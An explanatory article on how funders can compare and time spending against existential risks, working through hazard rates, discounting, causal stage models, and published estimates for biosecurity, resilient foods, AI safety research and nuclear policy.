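# Comparing interventions against existential risk and timing the effort to reduce it

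## The decision and the quantities it depends on

Existential risk is the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. Researchers worry most about engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Asteroids and very large volcanic eruptions are older dangers, and most estimates put their risk much lower. Governments, charities and scientists can help lower these risks, but they have limited money and trained people, so they have to choose which work to support and when to do it. Research on that choice draws on moral philosophy, forecasting and the economics of public spending.

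Suppose a foundation has $1 billion to spend on reducing existential risk. It could buy pandemic defences, such as protective equipment and the monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens. It could prepare food supplies for a year in which smoke from a nuclear war or ash from a huge volcanic eruption blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. Or it could fund AI safety research, meaning technical work on making powerful AI systems do what people intend. It could spend the money this year, or invest it and spend it later, when the foundation may be richer and better informed but some of the dangers may already have arrived.

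These programmes have little in common. Protective equipment helps in mild pandemics as well as terrible ones. Stored food does not prevent a war and helps only after one. AI research helps only if its results reach developers before they build the dangerous system. To compare the programmes, the foundation needs quantities that mean the same thing for each.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

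Nick Bostrom (2013), quoted in David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, defines an existential catastrophe as an event that either prematurely wipes out the intelligent life that arose on Earth or causes the "permanent and drastic destruction" of what that life could have achieved. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) shortens this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes, as MichaelA (2020) explains in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

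"Potential" is vague, and philosophers have tried to define it more precisely. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) proposed a definition based on expected value, the average worth of possible futures, weighted by probability. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares several definitions and suggests that the best reading of "potential" brings two of them together.

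A funder can ignore most of that debate, but needs to settle how severe a disaster must be to count as existential. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that a disaster from which humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia, is not an existential catastrophe. They cite Ord's estimates of about 5% for a full-scale nuclear war in the next 100 years and 1 in 1,000, a fiftieth as much, for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. A foundation that cares about the billions who might starve and another that cares only about the permanent loss of the future could agree on every fact about nuclear war and still rank the food programme very differently. Shulman and Thornley themselves analyse "global catastrophes", defined as events that kill at least 5 billion people, so their figures need adjustment before they can be applied to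 existential risk.

Ord's best-known estimate is a one-in-six total chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He puts the risk from unaligned AI (systems whose aims conflict with human ones) at 1 in 10 and the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that he built the AI figure from a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. He also dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, which is the relevant deadline for a funder and may come long before anyone dies.

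These are one careful person's judgements. Ord says they should show the right order of magnitude, but that each could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA suspects that even this margin is too narrow. In 2025, on a podcast from The Generalist, Ord still gave a figure of roughly one in six. The figure is a useful example of the inputs people use in these decisions, and every calculation that starts from it is subject to the same uncertainty.

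### Rates, totals and reductions

A figure for a century has to become a figure for a year before it can help anyone decide when to spend. The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period, provided it has not happened before. Cumulative risk is the chance that it happens at any time within a longer span. If the hazard rate is a constant *h* per year, then

cumulative risk over *n* years = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

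If existential risk is 0.2% a year, humanity's chance of surviving a century is 0.998 to the power of 100, or about 82%, so the cumulative risk is about 18%. Adding the annual risks gives 20%, which is too high because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived until then. The error grows with the annual risk. At 2% a year, addition gives an impossible 200% for the century, while the correct figure is about 87%.

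A risk over a century can also be converted into an annual risk, so one in six over a century corresponds to about 0.18% a year. Shulman and Thornley combine risks of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war by multiplying the chances of escaping each. This gives a 17% risk of global catastrophce in 100 years, which they convert into 1.85% per decade. Their 17% is close to Ord's one in six only by coincidence, since it includes wars that humanity would survive and leaves out several of Ord's smaller categories.

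Both conversions assume a constant rate, and Shulman and Thornley give reasons to doubt it: the worst of the danger from AI and pandemics may lie more than a decade off, though people may also be better prepared by then. The shape matters a great deal for timing. A hazard of 0.2% a year for a century and a hazard of 2% a year for one decade, followed by none at all, both produce a cumulative risk of about 18%. A foundation that waits ten years still has most of the risk in front of it in the first case. In the second it has nothing left to reduce. (A milder version of the second case is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period and will be almost entirely safe once it ends.)

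A reduction in risk can be stated in absolute terms, as a number of percentage points, or in relative terms, as a share of the original risk. Because absolute reductions are usually small, analysts often count them in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point (0.01%). The same relative reduction removes more basis points from a larger risk. Ord puts existential risk this century at about 0.1% from nuclear war, 3.3% from engineered pandemics and 10% from AI, so lowering each by a tenth would remove about 1, 33 and 100 basis points respectively.

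AI research may still not be the best use of money, because cutting one risk by a tenth may cost far more than cutting another by a tenth. Thorstad notes that reducing a risk from 20% to 10% may well be harder than reducing it from 2% to 1%, although both halve the risk. The baseline is also uncertain. If Ord's pandemic estimate is off by the factor of three he allows, the 33 basis points could be 11 or 100.

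Stating a reduction in both absolute and relative terms helps to check whether it is believable. Shulman and Thornley expect a package of measures by the United States government to lower the risk of global catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and they think 0.5 is a better estimate. Relative to their baseline risk of 1.85%, the lower figure is a cut of about 5% and the higher one a cut of more than a quarter. The larger cut is a lot to expect from one country's spending, although both figures sound modest in percentage points.

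### The difference the money makes

The marginal effect of a programme is what the next unit of money or labour achieves, not the average over all units. Shulman and Thornley put the cost of their package at less than $400 billion over ten years. If it removes 10 basis points, each billion dollars removes 0.025 of a basis point on average. The foundation can learn little from that average about the effect of its own billion, because the items differ so much in size. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that a US-wide pathogen monitoring network would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run, whereas they allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. One billion dollars would run the network for about five weeks or cover a tenth of the AI budget.

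The effect also depends on how much others have already spent. Many analysts assume logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of total resources adds the same amount to the chance of success. Under that assumption, a billion dollars does more in a small field than in a large one.

A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened anyway. Suppose that a stockpile of protective equipment lowers the yearly hazard from pandemics by 1 basis point. Over a century that comes to nearly 100 basis points. But if a government would have bought the same stockpile five years later, the foundation has added only five years of protection, or about 5 basis points. (It may also have freed public money for something else, which could be better or worse.)

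Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with an enormous set of worlds that resemble ours and differ only where the evidence leaves room for doubt, with each possibility appearing in proportion to its support from the evidence. Their claim of a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk means that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds. This count excludes worlds where no catastrophe was coming, where one happens despite the package, and where somebody else would have prevented it.

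Ord's estimate of one in six already allows for the efforts he expects people to make. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his figure would be about one in three if humanity carried on mostly ignoring the risks. A foundation that uses one in three as its baseline will take credit for work that others were going to do.

An estimate of risk can also fall without anyone having made the world safer. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* illustrates the difference with two examples from climate change. Countries have lowered their emissions below the path they would otherwise have followed, which reduced the risk. Climate scientists also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made the extreme outcomes look less probable. In the second case, the risk had been lower than estimated all along. Such knowledge does not itself reduce the risk,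 but it is worth paying for if it redirects later spending.

### Discounting later benefits

The choice between this year and a later one brings in the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits are marked down. At a rate *r*, a benefit that arrives in *t* years counts for 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of the same benefit today. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which tells officials how to appraise public projects, builds the rate from separate parts:

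*r* = δ + *L* + μ*g*.

Here δ is pure time preference, society's impatience to have benefits sooner, and *L* is an allowance for catastrophic risk. The last term, μ*g*, is a wealth effect. If people will be richer later, an extra pound will do them less good, so the expected growth of consumption per person (*g*) is multiplied by a measure of how fast the value of extra consumption falls (μ). The UK government's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review of June 2026, gives the values then in force as 0.5% for δ, 1% for *L* and 2% for μ*g*, which total 3.5%. At that rate, a benefit thirty years away keeps about 36% of its value.

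For existential risk, the parts of the discount rate have to be considered separately because they have different justifications. Pure time preference is a moral position. At 0.5% a year, a life saved in ten years counts for about 5% less than a life saved now, only because it comes later. Many philosophers and some economists reject this, and the research centre CETEx advised the British review to set pure time preference to zero. The wealth effect concerns people's consumption rather than their survival, and British officials already leave it out when they appraise health benefits, which they discount at 1.5%.

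The chance that a catastrophe comes first is a matter of fact, not preference, so even a foundation with no impatience has to allow for it. Food stores planned for ten years from now are useless if humanity goes extinct in year five. At a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, this risk reduces the value of a benefit ten years away by about 2%, which on its own is a weak reason to hurry. At 2% a year, the reduction is 18%.

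The British *L* is a poor guide to the size of that hazard because it covers a much wider class of risks. The UK government describes it as an allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out. If it were read as a yearly chance of extinction, 1% would compound to 63% over a century, nearly four times Ord's figure. A model that already includes the chance of surviving to each year should not discount for catastrophe as well, because that would count the same danger twice.

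### From an estimate to a decision

With these quantities, the foundation can work through the decision in steps. It first estimates how far each programme would lower a particular risk, and over what period. It then adjusts for what other funders spend or soon will, because what its own billion adds depends on their spending. To compare food stockpiles with AI research, it must convert the results into a common unit, such as basis points of existential risk reduced per billion dollars. It next estimates the value of the reduction, which depends on the risks that remain, because humanity could survive this century and still perish in the next.

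The foundation needs this before it can choose the timing. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* lists reasons to focus on near risks and reasons to focus on later ones. People see near dangers more clearly, and only people working now can act on this year's risks. But later risks may be larger, and early work that builds skills and institutions can increase the total effort against them. After spending the money, the foundation should check whether the risk fell and use the result to decide whether to continue.

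The first and last steps in this sequence, estimating the effect and checking it, are the hardest. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can compare malaria deaths in villages with and without nets, but no such comparison is possible for existential risk. An existential catastrophe has never occurred, so there is no frequency to measure. And because extinction would leave nobody to record it, any people who look back at their history will find that they have always survived, whether they were safe or merely lucky.

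Humanity's long survival is evidence that the risk from natural causes is low. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries, and at a risk of 1% a century the chance of lasting that long would be about two in a billion. Ord concludes that natural causes pose a risk of less than roughly 1 in 2,000 a century. The argument does not apply to engineered pathogens or advanced AI, which are too new, and survival so far is only weak evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year for the past eighty years, the world would still have had a 45% chance of avoiding it.

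Waiting also will not show whether a programme worked. If the foundation cut a 10% risk to 9%, it would raise the chance of survival from 90% to 91%. Someone who saw at the end of the century that humanity had survived would have almost no more reason than before to think the money had helped. Shulman and Thornley therefore rely on indirect evidence: near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical extrapolation, trends in technology and the published judgements of people who have studied the risks.

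## Estimating how far an intervention lowers a risk

Without a trial to measure a programme's effect, the foundation has to estimate it. It can build a causal model, which splits the path to catastrophe into stages, each with an estimated probability, and then recalculate the risk with the programme in place. It can also ask well-informed people to estimate the risk with and without the programme. Published estimates often combine the two methods, because the probabilities in a causal model usually come from somebody's judgement.

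### The stages of a catastrophe

In 2020 Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divided the path to human extinction into three stages. A catastrophe has to start, grow until it is global, and then kill everyone. Humanity has a layer of defence at each stage. Prevention keeps the catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from growing, and resilience keeps people alive if it grows anyway. The scheme also works for existential catastrophes in general if the last stage includes a collapse from which the survivors never recover. The risk is then

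P(it starts) × P(it becomes global, if it starts) × P(it becomes existential, if it is global).

In a made-up example for engineered pandemics, the chance of a serious outbreak over a century is 20%, the chance that such an outbreak becomes a global catastrophe is 10%, and the chance that the global catastrophe becomes existential is 5%. These multiply to an existential risk of 0.1%, or 10 basis points. Halving any one of the three probabilities would halve that risk, removing 5 basis points.

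The costs could differ greatly. Suppose halving the chance of an outbreak takes $20 billion of laboratory security and checks on DNA orders. Halving the chance that it becomes global takes $5 billion of monitoring and vaccine capacity, and halving the last probability takes $1 billion of well-stocked refuges. The foundation gets the same reduction in existential risk from refuges as from prevention, at a twentieth of the price. But refuges would help far fewer people in ordinary disasters, because they do nothing in the nine out of ten outbreaks that never become global.

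In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) read the scheme as advice to fund all three layers about equally, since each probably still contains some cheap opportunities. That is a sensible starting point when nothing is known about the costs, but once the foundation has cost estimates, it should use them.

The value of strengthening one layer also depends on how strong the others are. Carrying out all three programmes would lower the risk from 10 basis points to 1.25, a reduction of 8.75, whereas adding the three separate estimates would give 15. If governments had already halved the chances of an outbreak and of global spread, the refuges would remove only 1.25 basis points.

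A less obvious mistake is to treat the stages as independent. Suppose the 20% chance of an outbreak consists of an 18% chance of a laboratory accident and a 2% chance of a deliberate attack. An escaped strain has a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and that catastrophe has a 1% chance of becoming existential. For a pathogen designed as a weapon, those chances are 50% and 9%. Accidents then contribute 0.9 basis points of existential risk and attacks contribute 9, for nearly the same total as before.

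If a safety programme halves the number of accidents, the chance of an outbreak falls from 20% to 11%. An analyst who leaves the average figures for the later stages unchanged will credit the programme with a reduction of 4.5 basis points. The real reduction is 0.45 basis points, because most of the outbreaks it prevents would have ended well anyway.

### An estimate for biosecurity

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the cost of saving a year of life by protecting the world against biological threats. Their programme would bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimal international standards. The World Bank had priced this at $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and expected it to prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie allowed $250 billion for a century of protection, with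 upgrades, and used the formula

cost per life-year saved = *C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*).

*C* is the cost of the programme, *N* the number of events expected in a century, *L* the life-years lost in each event, and *R* the relative reduction in risk. For human extinction they set *L* at about 10^16 life-years, roughly the total for a population of 10 billion over 1.6 million years. They set *R* at 1%, much lower than the World Bank's 20%, because anyone trying to cause extinction would probably design the disease to defeat medical countermeasures.

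One of the three estimates of *N* came from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median answers were a 0.05% chance of extinction from a natural pandemic by 2100 and a 2% chance from an engineered one.

Another estimate started from experiments that make viruses more dangerous. A risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the annual chance that an accident in a US laboratory would cause a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and quadrupled the result to include other countries. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be existential, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

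Their last method was to extrapolate from past attacks and wars. In the terrorism data, an attack with ten times as many deaths is about a third as likely. Extending that pattern to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people, and assuming that a tenth of those would lead to extinction, gives an annual risk of about 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 5 in 10 million.

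| Basis for the risk estimate | Extinction risk per century | Reduction from the programme (basis points per century) | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 0.05% to 2% | 0.05 to 2 | $0.125 to $5 |
| Dangerous laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | 0.00016 to 0.008 | $31 to $1,600 |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | 0.005 to 0.014 | $18 to $50 |

The highest cost is more than 12,000 times the lowest, and all of that spread comes from *N*. *R* is 1% in every row, so the range leaves out any uncertainty about how well the programme works, which is what the foundation most wants to know.

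The 1% is also the weakest assumption. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue for it but have no data on it. The US government spent almost $13 billion a year on health security, and they knew of no quantitative assessment of how far that spending had lowered the risk of attacks or pandemics. If the right figure were 0.01%, every cost in the table would be a hundred times higher.

Their ranking could survive a fairly large error. Even at $1,600 per life-year, the programme looks more than 100 times as cost-effective against extinction as it does against smaller biological attacks. But most of that advantage comes from the 10^16 future life-years, and much less of it remains after discounting. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the cost rises to between $1,300 and $52,000 per life-year with the survey's risk figures and to at least $330,000 with the laboratory figures. Rich countries often treat anything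 under $100,000 as a reasonable price in healthcare, so the programme passes that test or fails it depending on which estimate of the risk is right. (Thorstad has recalculated published estimates of this kind to allow for the risks of later centuries.)

### Resilient foods against AI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues modelled spending on a resilient foods programme, an intervention in the resilience layer, and compared it with spending on safety research for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every human task at least as well as people. Resilient foods are those that people could produce with little sunlight after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar from wood fibre and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The programme would spend up to about $100 million on research and planning.

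They used a Monte Carlo model, which draws a value for each uncertain input from a range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of results. They ran it with two sets of inputs. Denkenberger chose one set using a survey of researchers on global catastrophes, and Sandberg chose the other. The average values of the main inputs were as follows.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
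|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of full-scale nuclear war between the US and Russia | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss avoided through the food programme | 30% | 20% |
| Chance per year of a sudden 10% fall in world food output | 3% | 0.9% |
| Share of long-term potential lost in such a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss avoided through the food programme | 30% | 30% |

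In the survey version, multiplying the three figures for nuclear war gives a gain of about 0.08% of humanity's long-term potential for each year the preparations are ready. The same calculation for food shortfalls gives 0.12%, for a total of 0.2% a year. In Sandberg's version, the total is about 0.008% a year, nearly all of it from nuclear war.

For the AGI side of the model, Denkenberger and colleagues started with the risk that AI poses to the long-term future, which averages about 5% over the next century. They assumed that doubling safety work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. If 500 people would otherwise be in the field, each additional researcher would avert 0.006% on average. They multiplied this by 1.4, because returns fall as the field grows, and by 2.3, because each recruit attracts others. One more researcher, whose career would cost $6 million, would then avert about 0.02%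 of the AI risk.

In the survey version, the next dollar for resilient foods was on average 400 times as cost-effective as another dollar for AGI safety, and it was the better choice in 98% of the simulation's draws. After $100 million of spending on foods, the advantage fell to a factor of 6, and foods were the better choice in 84% of draws. With Sandberg's inputs, the advantage was a factor of 100 for the next dollar and 4 after $100 million, and foods were the better choice in 99% and 93% of draws, respectively.

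Those percentages measure how often foods beat AGI safety when the inputs vary within the ranges the modellers chose. In the survey version, the result for foods depends most on how much of the long-term future a 10% food shortfall would destroy, and the two versions' estimates of that loss differ by a factor of more than 400. Sandberg's result depends most on the yearly chance of nuclear war. Denkenberger and colleagues had to set three inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges in the survey version, and five in Sandberg's, before AGI safety became the better use of the next dollar. They did not run the same test on the AGI inputs.

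The figures for lost potential are the weakest part of the model. Only eight of the 32 researchers surveyed replied. Four of them had links to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which ran the survey and develops resilient foods. Two of the eight had also co-written the paper. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this probably biased the answers in favour of foods.

The estimate depends heavily on these answers. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war this century at 0.1%, and in the survey version the food programme gains almost that much from nuclear war alone in little more than a year. The two measures differ slightly, because respondents could also count lasting damage short of an existential catastrophe, such as worse values in the societies that survive. Even so, a foundation that accepts Ord's figure can accept the survey's figures only if it makes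 a very large allowance for such damage.

### Asking people for the risk with and without a policy

A survey can also estimate directly how far an intervention lowers a risk. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a study from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which collects and tests predictions about important risks, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) recruited 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", who had outperformed others in earlier forecasting tournaments. The experts needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The typical participant spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

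Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Nearly all of them then estimated how that chance would change if governments adopted each of six policies. They also estimated how likely governments were to adopt each policy, both as things stood and if a non-profit group received $500 million to campaign for it.

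| Policy | Median cut in risk: experts | Median cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption, without and with $500 million: experts | Chance of adoption, without and with $500 million: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15%, 25% | 10%, 18% |
| "Failsafe" reviews of the risk of accidental or mistaken use | 20% | 10% | 15%, 30% | 7%, 10% |
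| Shared assessment of AI in nuclear command systems, and a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20%, 30% | 9%, 12% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% | 6.5%, 10% | 5%, 7% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to order a launch | 10% | 3% | 10%, 20% | 4%, 5% |
| Treaty to stop producing material for nuclear weapons | 9% | 3% | 5%, 6.5% | 5%, 9% |
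| All six together | 50% | 42% | | |

A donor pays for a better chance of adoption, not for the policy itself. The median expert thought the communications network would cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points and that $500 million would raise its chance of adoption by 10 points. Multiplying these gives an expected reduction of 8.5 basis points by 2045. The superforecasters' medians, 0.1 and 8 points, give 0.8 of a basis point. (Products of medians are rough, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.)

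These are reductions in the risk of a very deadly nuclear war, which is far less severe than an existential catastrophe. At Ord's ratio of one existential catastrophe for about every fifty full-scale nuclear wars, the experts' 8.5 basis points become less than 0.2 and the superforecasters' 0.8 become less than 0.02. Both figures are probably too high, because a war that kills 10 million people can be much smaller than a full-scale one.

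In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used a similar method to study a newer danger, the help that large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, could give people who want to make biological weapons. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. They estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

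The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the estimate rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their most advanced models proprietary and guarded them against "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. The safeguards therefore lowered the estimated annual risk in that scenario by 0.85 percentage points, or about two thirds.

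The safeguards lower the annual risk by 85 basis points only if AI gives that much help, so the foundation has to multiply that figure by the chance that it does. Anyone who accepts both median estimates, 0.3% overall and 1.25% in the scenario, can give the scenario a chance of at most 24%, because at any higher chance it alone would contribute more than 0.3%. At 24%, the expected reduction would be about 20 basis points a year. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would also fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

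A later FRI study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 forecasters about a laboratory trial before and after they saw its results. In the trial, Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks that form part of reconstructing a virus. About 5.2% of those with access to LLMs completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant.

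Most forecasters had expected the AI systems to help, and the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2% among the 65 who answered again. The median rose to 0.7% when forecasters were asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so its result may not hold for the more capable ones that followed. But its design is useful to a funder because researchers can measure one stage of the causal path and forecasters can estimate how much that stage affects the final risk.

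*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines the approaches in another way. Six experts and five superforecasters checked its causal model, in which AI assistance raises the annual risk from 0.15% to 1.0%. Such a check can reveal a stage that the modeller misjudged, but it adds less if the reviewers rely on the same evidence as the modeller.

### How the estimates go wrong

A precise figure can come from a very imprecise process. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), their answers ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a 4-million-fold difference. Reporting only the median would hide this disagreement.

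The nuclear policy study has a milder version of the same problem. The median expert thought the communications network would remove 0.85 percentage points of risk, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.02 to 4.4. Combining medians can also mislead a funder. The median expert expected the treaty on weapons material to cut the risk by 9%, and the median estimate of the risk was 5%. Multiplying these gives a fall of 0.45 percentage points, but the median estimate of the fall was only 0.01. Presumably, most of the experts who expected the treaty to make a large relative difference did not think the risk was high.

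Experts can allow for overlap between programmes when asked about their combined effect. Combining the experts' median estimates for the six nuclear policies, as though each worked independently, gives a 65% cut in risk. When Williams and colleagues asked about the whole package, the median expert said 50%. The superforecasters' separate medians combine to a 36% cut, but their median for the package was 42%, which suggests they expected the policies to reinforce each other slightly. A funder who plans to support several programmes should ask about their combined effect.

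The resilient-food model leaves out a larger connection by treating the risks from nuclear winter and from AGI as independent. A nuclear war might set AI development back by decades, and AGI might either end humanity or make food shortages easy to solve. Denkenberger and colleagues say that the two halves of the model should depend on each other and that they did not know how to model that dependence.

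The wording of a question can influence the answer. The resilient-food survey's question about "the percent mitigation" that a programme would bring presupposes that it would bring some. Forecasters can also confuse what an intervention would cause with what it would reveal. An arms control treaty between the United States and Russia would be good news partly because it would limit weapons and partly because it would show that the two governments were getting on better, but only the limits are an effect of the treaty. A forecaster who imagines a world with the treaty will count both, so Williams and colleagues told participants to consider only causal effects. It is hard to know how well people can follow that instruction.

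People may also not stand by their answers to hypothetical questions. In FRI's 2025 study, the median expert said the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic would be 1.5% if an AI system matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. One of OpenAI's models had done so by April of that year. Yet the median in the later survey by Parry and colleagues was still 0.3% before participants saw the results of the trial. The comparison is imperfect because the panels and the definitions of an outbreak were not identical, but it gives the foundation a reason to treat estimates of "the risk if *X* happens" as weaker evidence than estimates of "the risk now".

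Some of these estimates also include work that others would do anyway. AI companies and governments may well introduce some of the safeguards in FRI's scenario without the foundation's help, so the foundation cannot take credit for the whole fall from 1.25% to 0.4%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie compare a world with a full century of stronger health systems to one without them, although many countries will improve their hospitals anyway. Williams and colleagues avoided this mistake for the policies by asking how likely they were to be adopted with and without $500 million, though a second donor with another $500 million would need a new estimate.

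### Programmes that raise another risk

A programme can lower one risk and raise another, so its effect is the sum of the changes in every risk it affects. The virus experiments in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation, for example, may help scientists prepare for a pandemic but may also cause one. With deliberate misuse included, the US figures give an annual chance of 0.004% to 0.2% that the research leads to a global pandemic. Suppose the chance of a comparable pandemic from other causes is 2% a year. The research would then have to cut that chance by between 0.2% and 10% of its size to offset the risk it adds.

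Preparing for a disaster could also make people less careful to avoid it. If leaders believed their countries could feed themselves after a nuclear war, they might keep larger arsenals. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated the size of this effect from the Cold War. The theory of nuclear winter raised the expected death toll of a full-scale war about tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions, and arsenals then shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended. They judged that the smaller arsenals lowered the damage of a possible war by about 10%. An increase of roughly 1,000% in expected harm had led to a 10% reduction in damage, which suggests the food programme would lose about 1% of its benefit. The survey version of their model used 4%, and Sandberg's version used 0.4%.

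This is a single historical episode with several other possible explanations, including the Soviet Union's financial problems, so it cannot support a precise estimate. A break-even calculation is more informative. If resilient foods avoid 30% of the long-term loss from a nuclear war, war would have to become about 43% more likely before the programme did net harm to the long-term future. That would be a very large increase for research on seaweed and mushrooms to cause. The margin is smaller for a donor who also cares about the people the bombs would kill directly, because the programme does nothing for them.

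Experts sometimes disagree even about whether a policy does good or harm. In the nuclear study, 64% of experts thought ending the US president's sole authority to launch would lower the risk, but 8% thought it would raise it, as did 11% of the superforecasters. Those who expected a higher risk feared that the United States would react too slowly in a crisis and that its threat to retaliate would become less believable. The median estimate, a 10% cut in risk, does not show that the policy might raise it. A few experts expected harm from adopting all six policies, because so much change at once could be destabilising.

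### Why put a number on it at all

Williams and colleagues still argue against leaving the numbers out and relying on experienced people, because people without numbers still hold views about probability, and vague language conceals those views. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30% and described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance". Kennedy reportedly thought the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers took the phrase "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

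Williams and colleagues also cite evidence that the detail in forecasts can be informative. In another study from 2018, forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them into broad bands like those of ordinary speech. The questions were geopolitical and their answers soon became known, so the result may not apply to catastrophes decades away. Williams and colleagues accept that numbers can make forecasts seem more certain than they are, and they ask forecasters to state their confidence and explain how they reached their figures.

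The better argument for explicit guesses is that other people can criticise them. A foundation that favours resilient foods on instinct is also assuming how much of the future a food shortfall would destroy, but nobody can see what it assumes. Because Denkenberger and colleagues wrote their estimates down, readers can see that two of the co-authors differ by a factor of 400, or put a different figure into the online version of the model. Similarly, anyone who doubts Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1% can replace it and quickly recalculate the cost.

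This defence works only if the foundation is willing to change its mind. It should vary each doubtful input and see whether its choice changes. If the choice depends on one guess, it may be worth paying for better evidence before committing the rest of the money. Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend more research on the size of biological risks before anyone spends large sums based on unreliable estimates.

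## How returns fall as more is spent on a problem

The foundation's money will add to what others spend. The next dollar usually does less good than the average dollar, because sensible funders fund the best opportunities first. Suppose a field has three possible projects that cost $10 million each and would remove 6, 3 and 1 basis points of existential risk this century. If other funders have paid for the first two, they have removed an average of 0.45 basis points per million dollars, while the foundation's next million, spent on the third, would remove 0.1.

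Funders can seldom rank projects this neatly, especially in research, where nobody knows beforehand what will work. Returns can still be expected to fall. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt derived a simple rule for when a funder has almost no idea how hard a problem is.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

The rule is meant for problems that need to be solved only once, such as designing an economical fusion reactor or proving a mathematical conjecture. Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a difficulty, *D*, the amount of resources needed to solve it. Spending achieves nothing until the total reaches *D*, at which point the whole problem is solved. The true curve is therefore a single step, but the funder does not know where it is and can only estimate the chance that a given budget will reach it.

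Suppose we know only that a problem's difficulty, measured as the cost of solving it, is between $1 million and $1 billion. Cotton-Barratt spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, which gives a one-third chance to each of the ranges $1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and $100 million to $1 billion. Treating every dollar figure as equally likely would imply a 90% chance that the problem costs more than $100 million, which is a strong claim to make when we know only the range.

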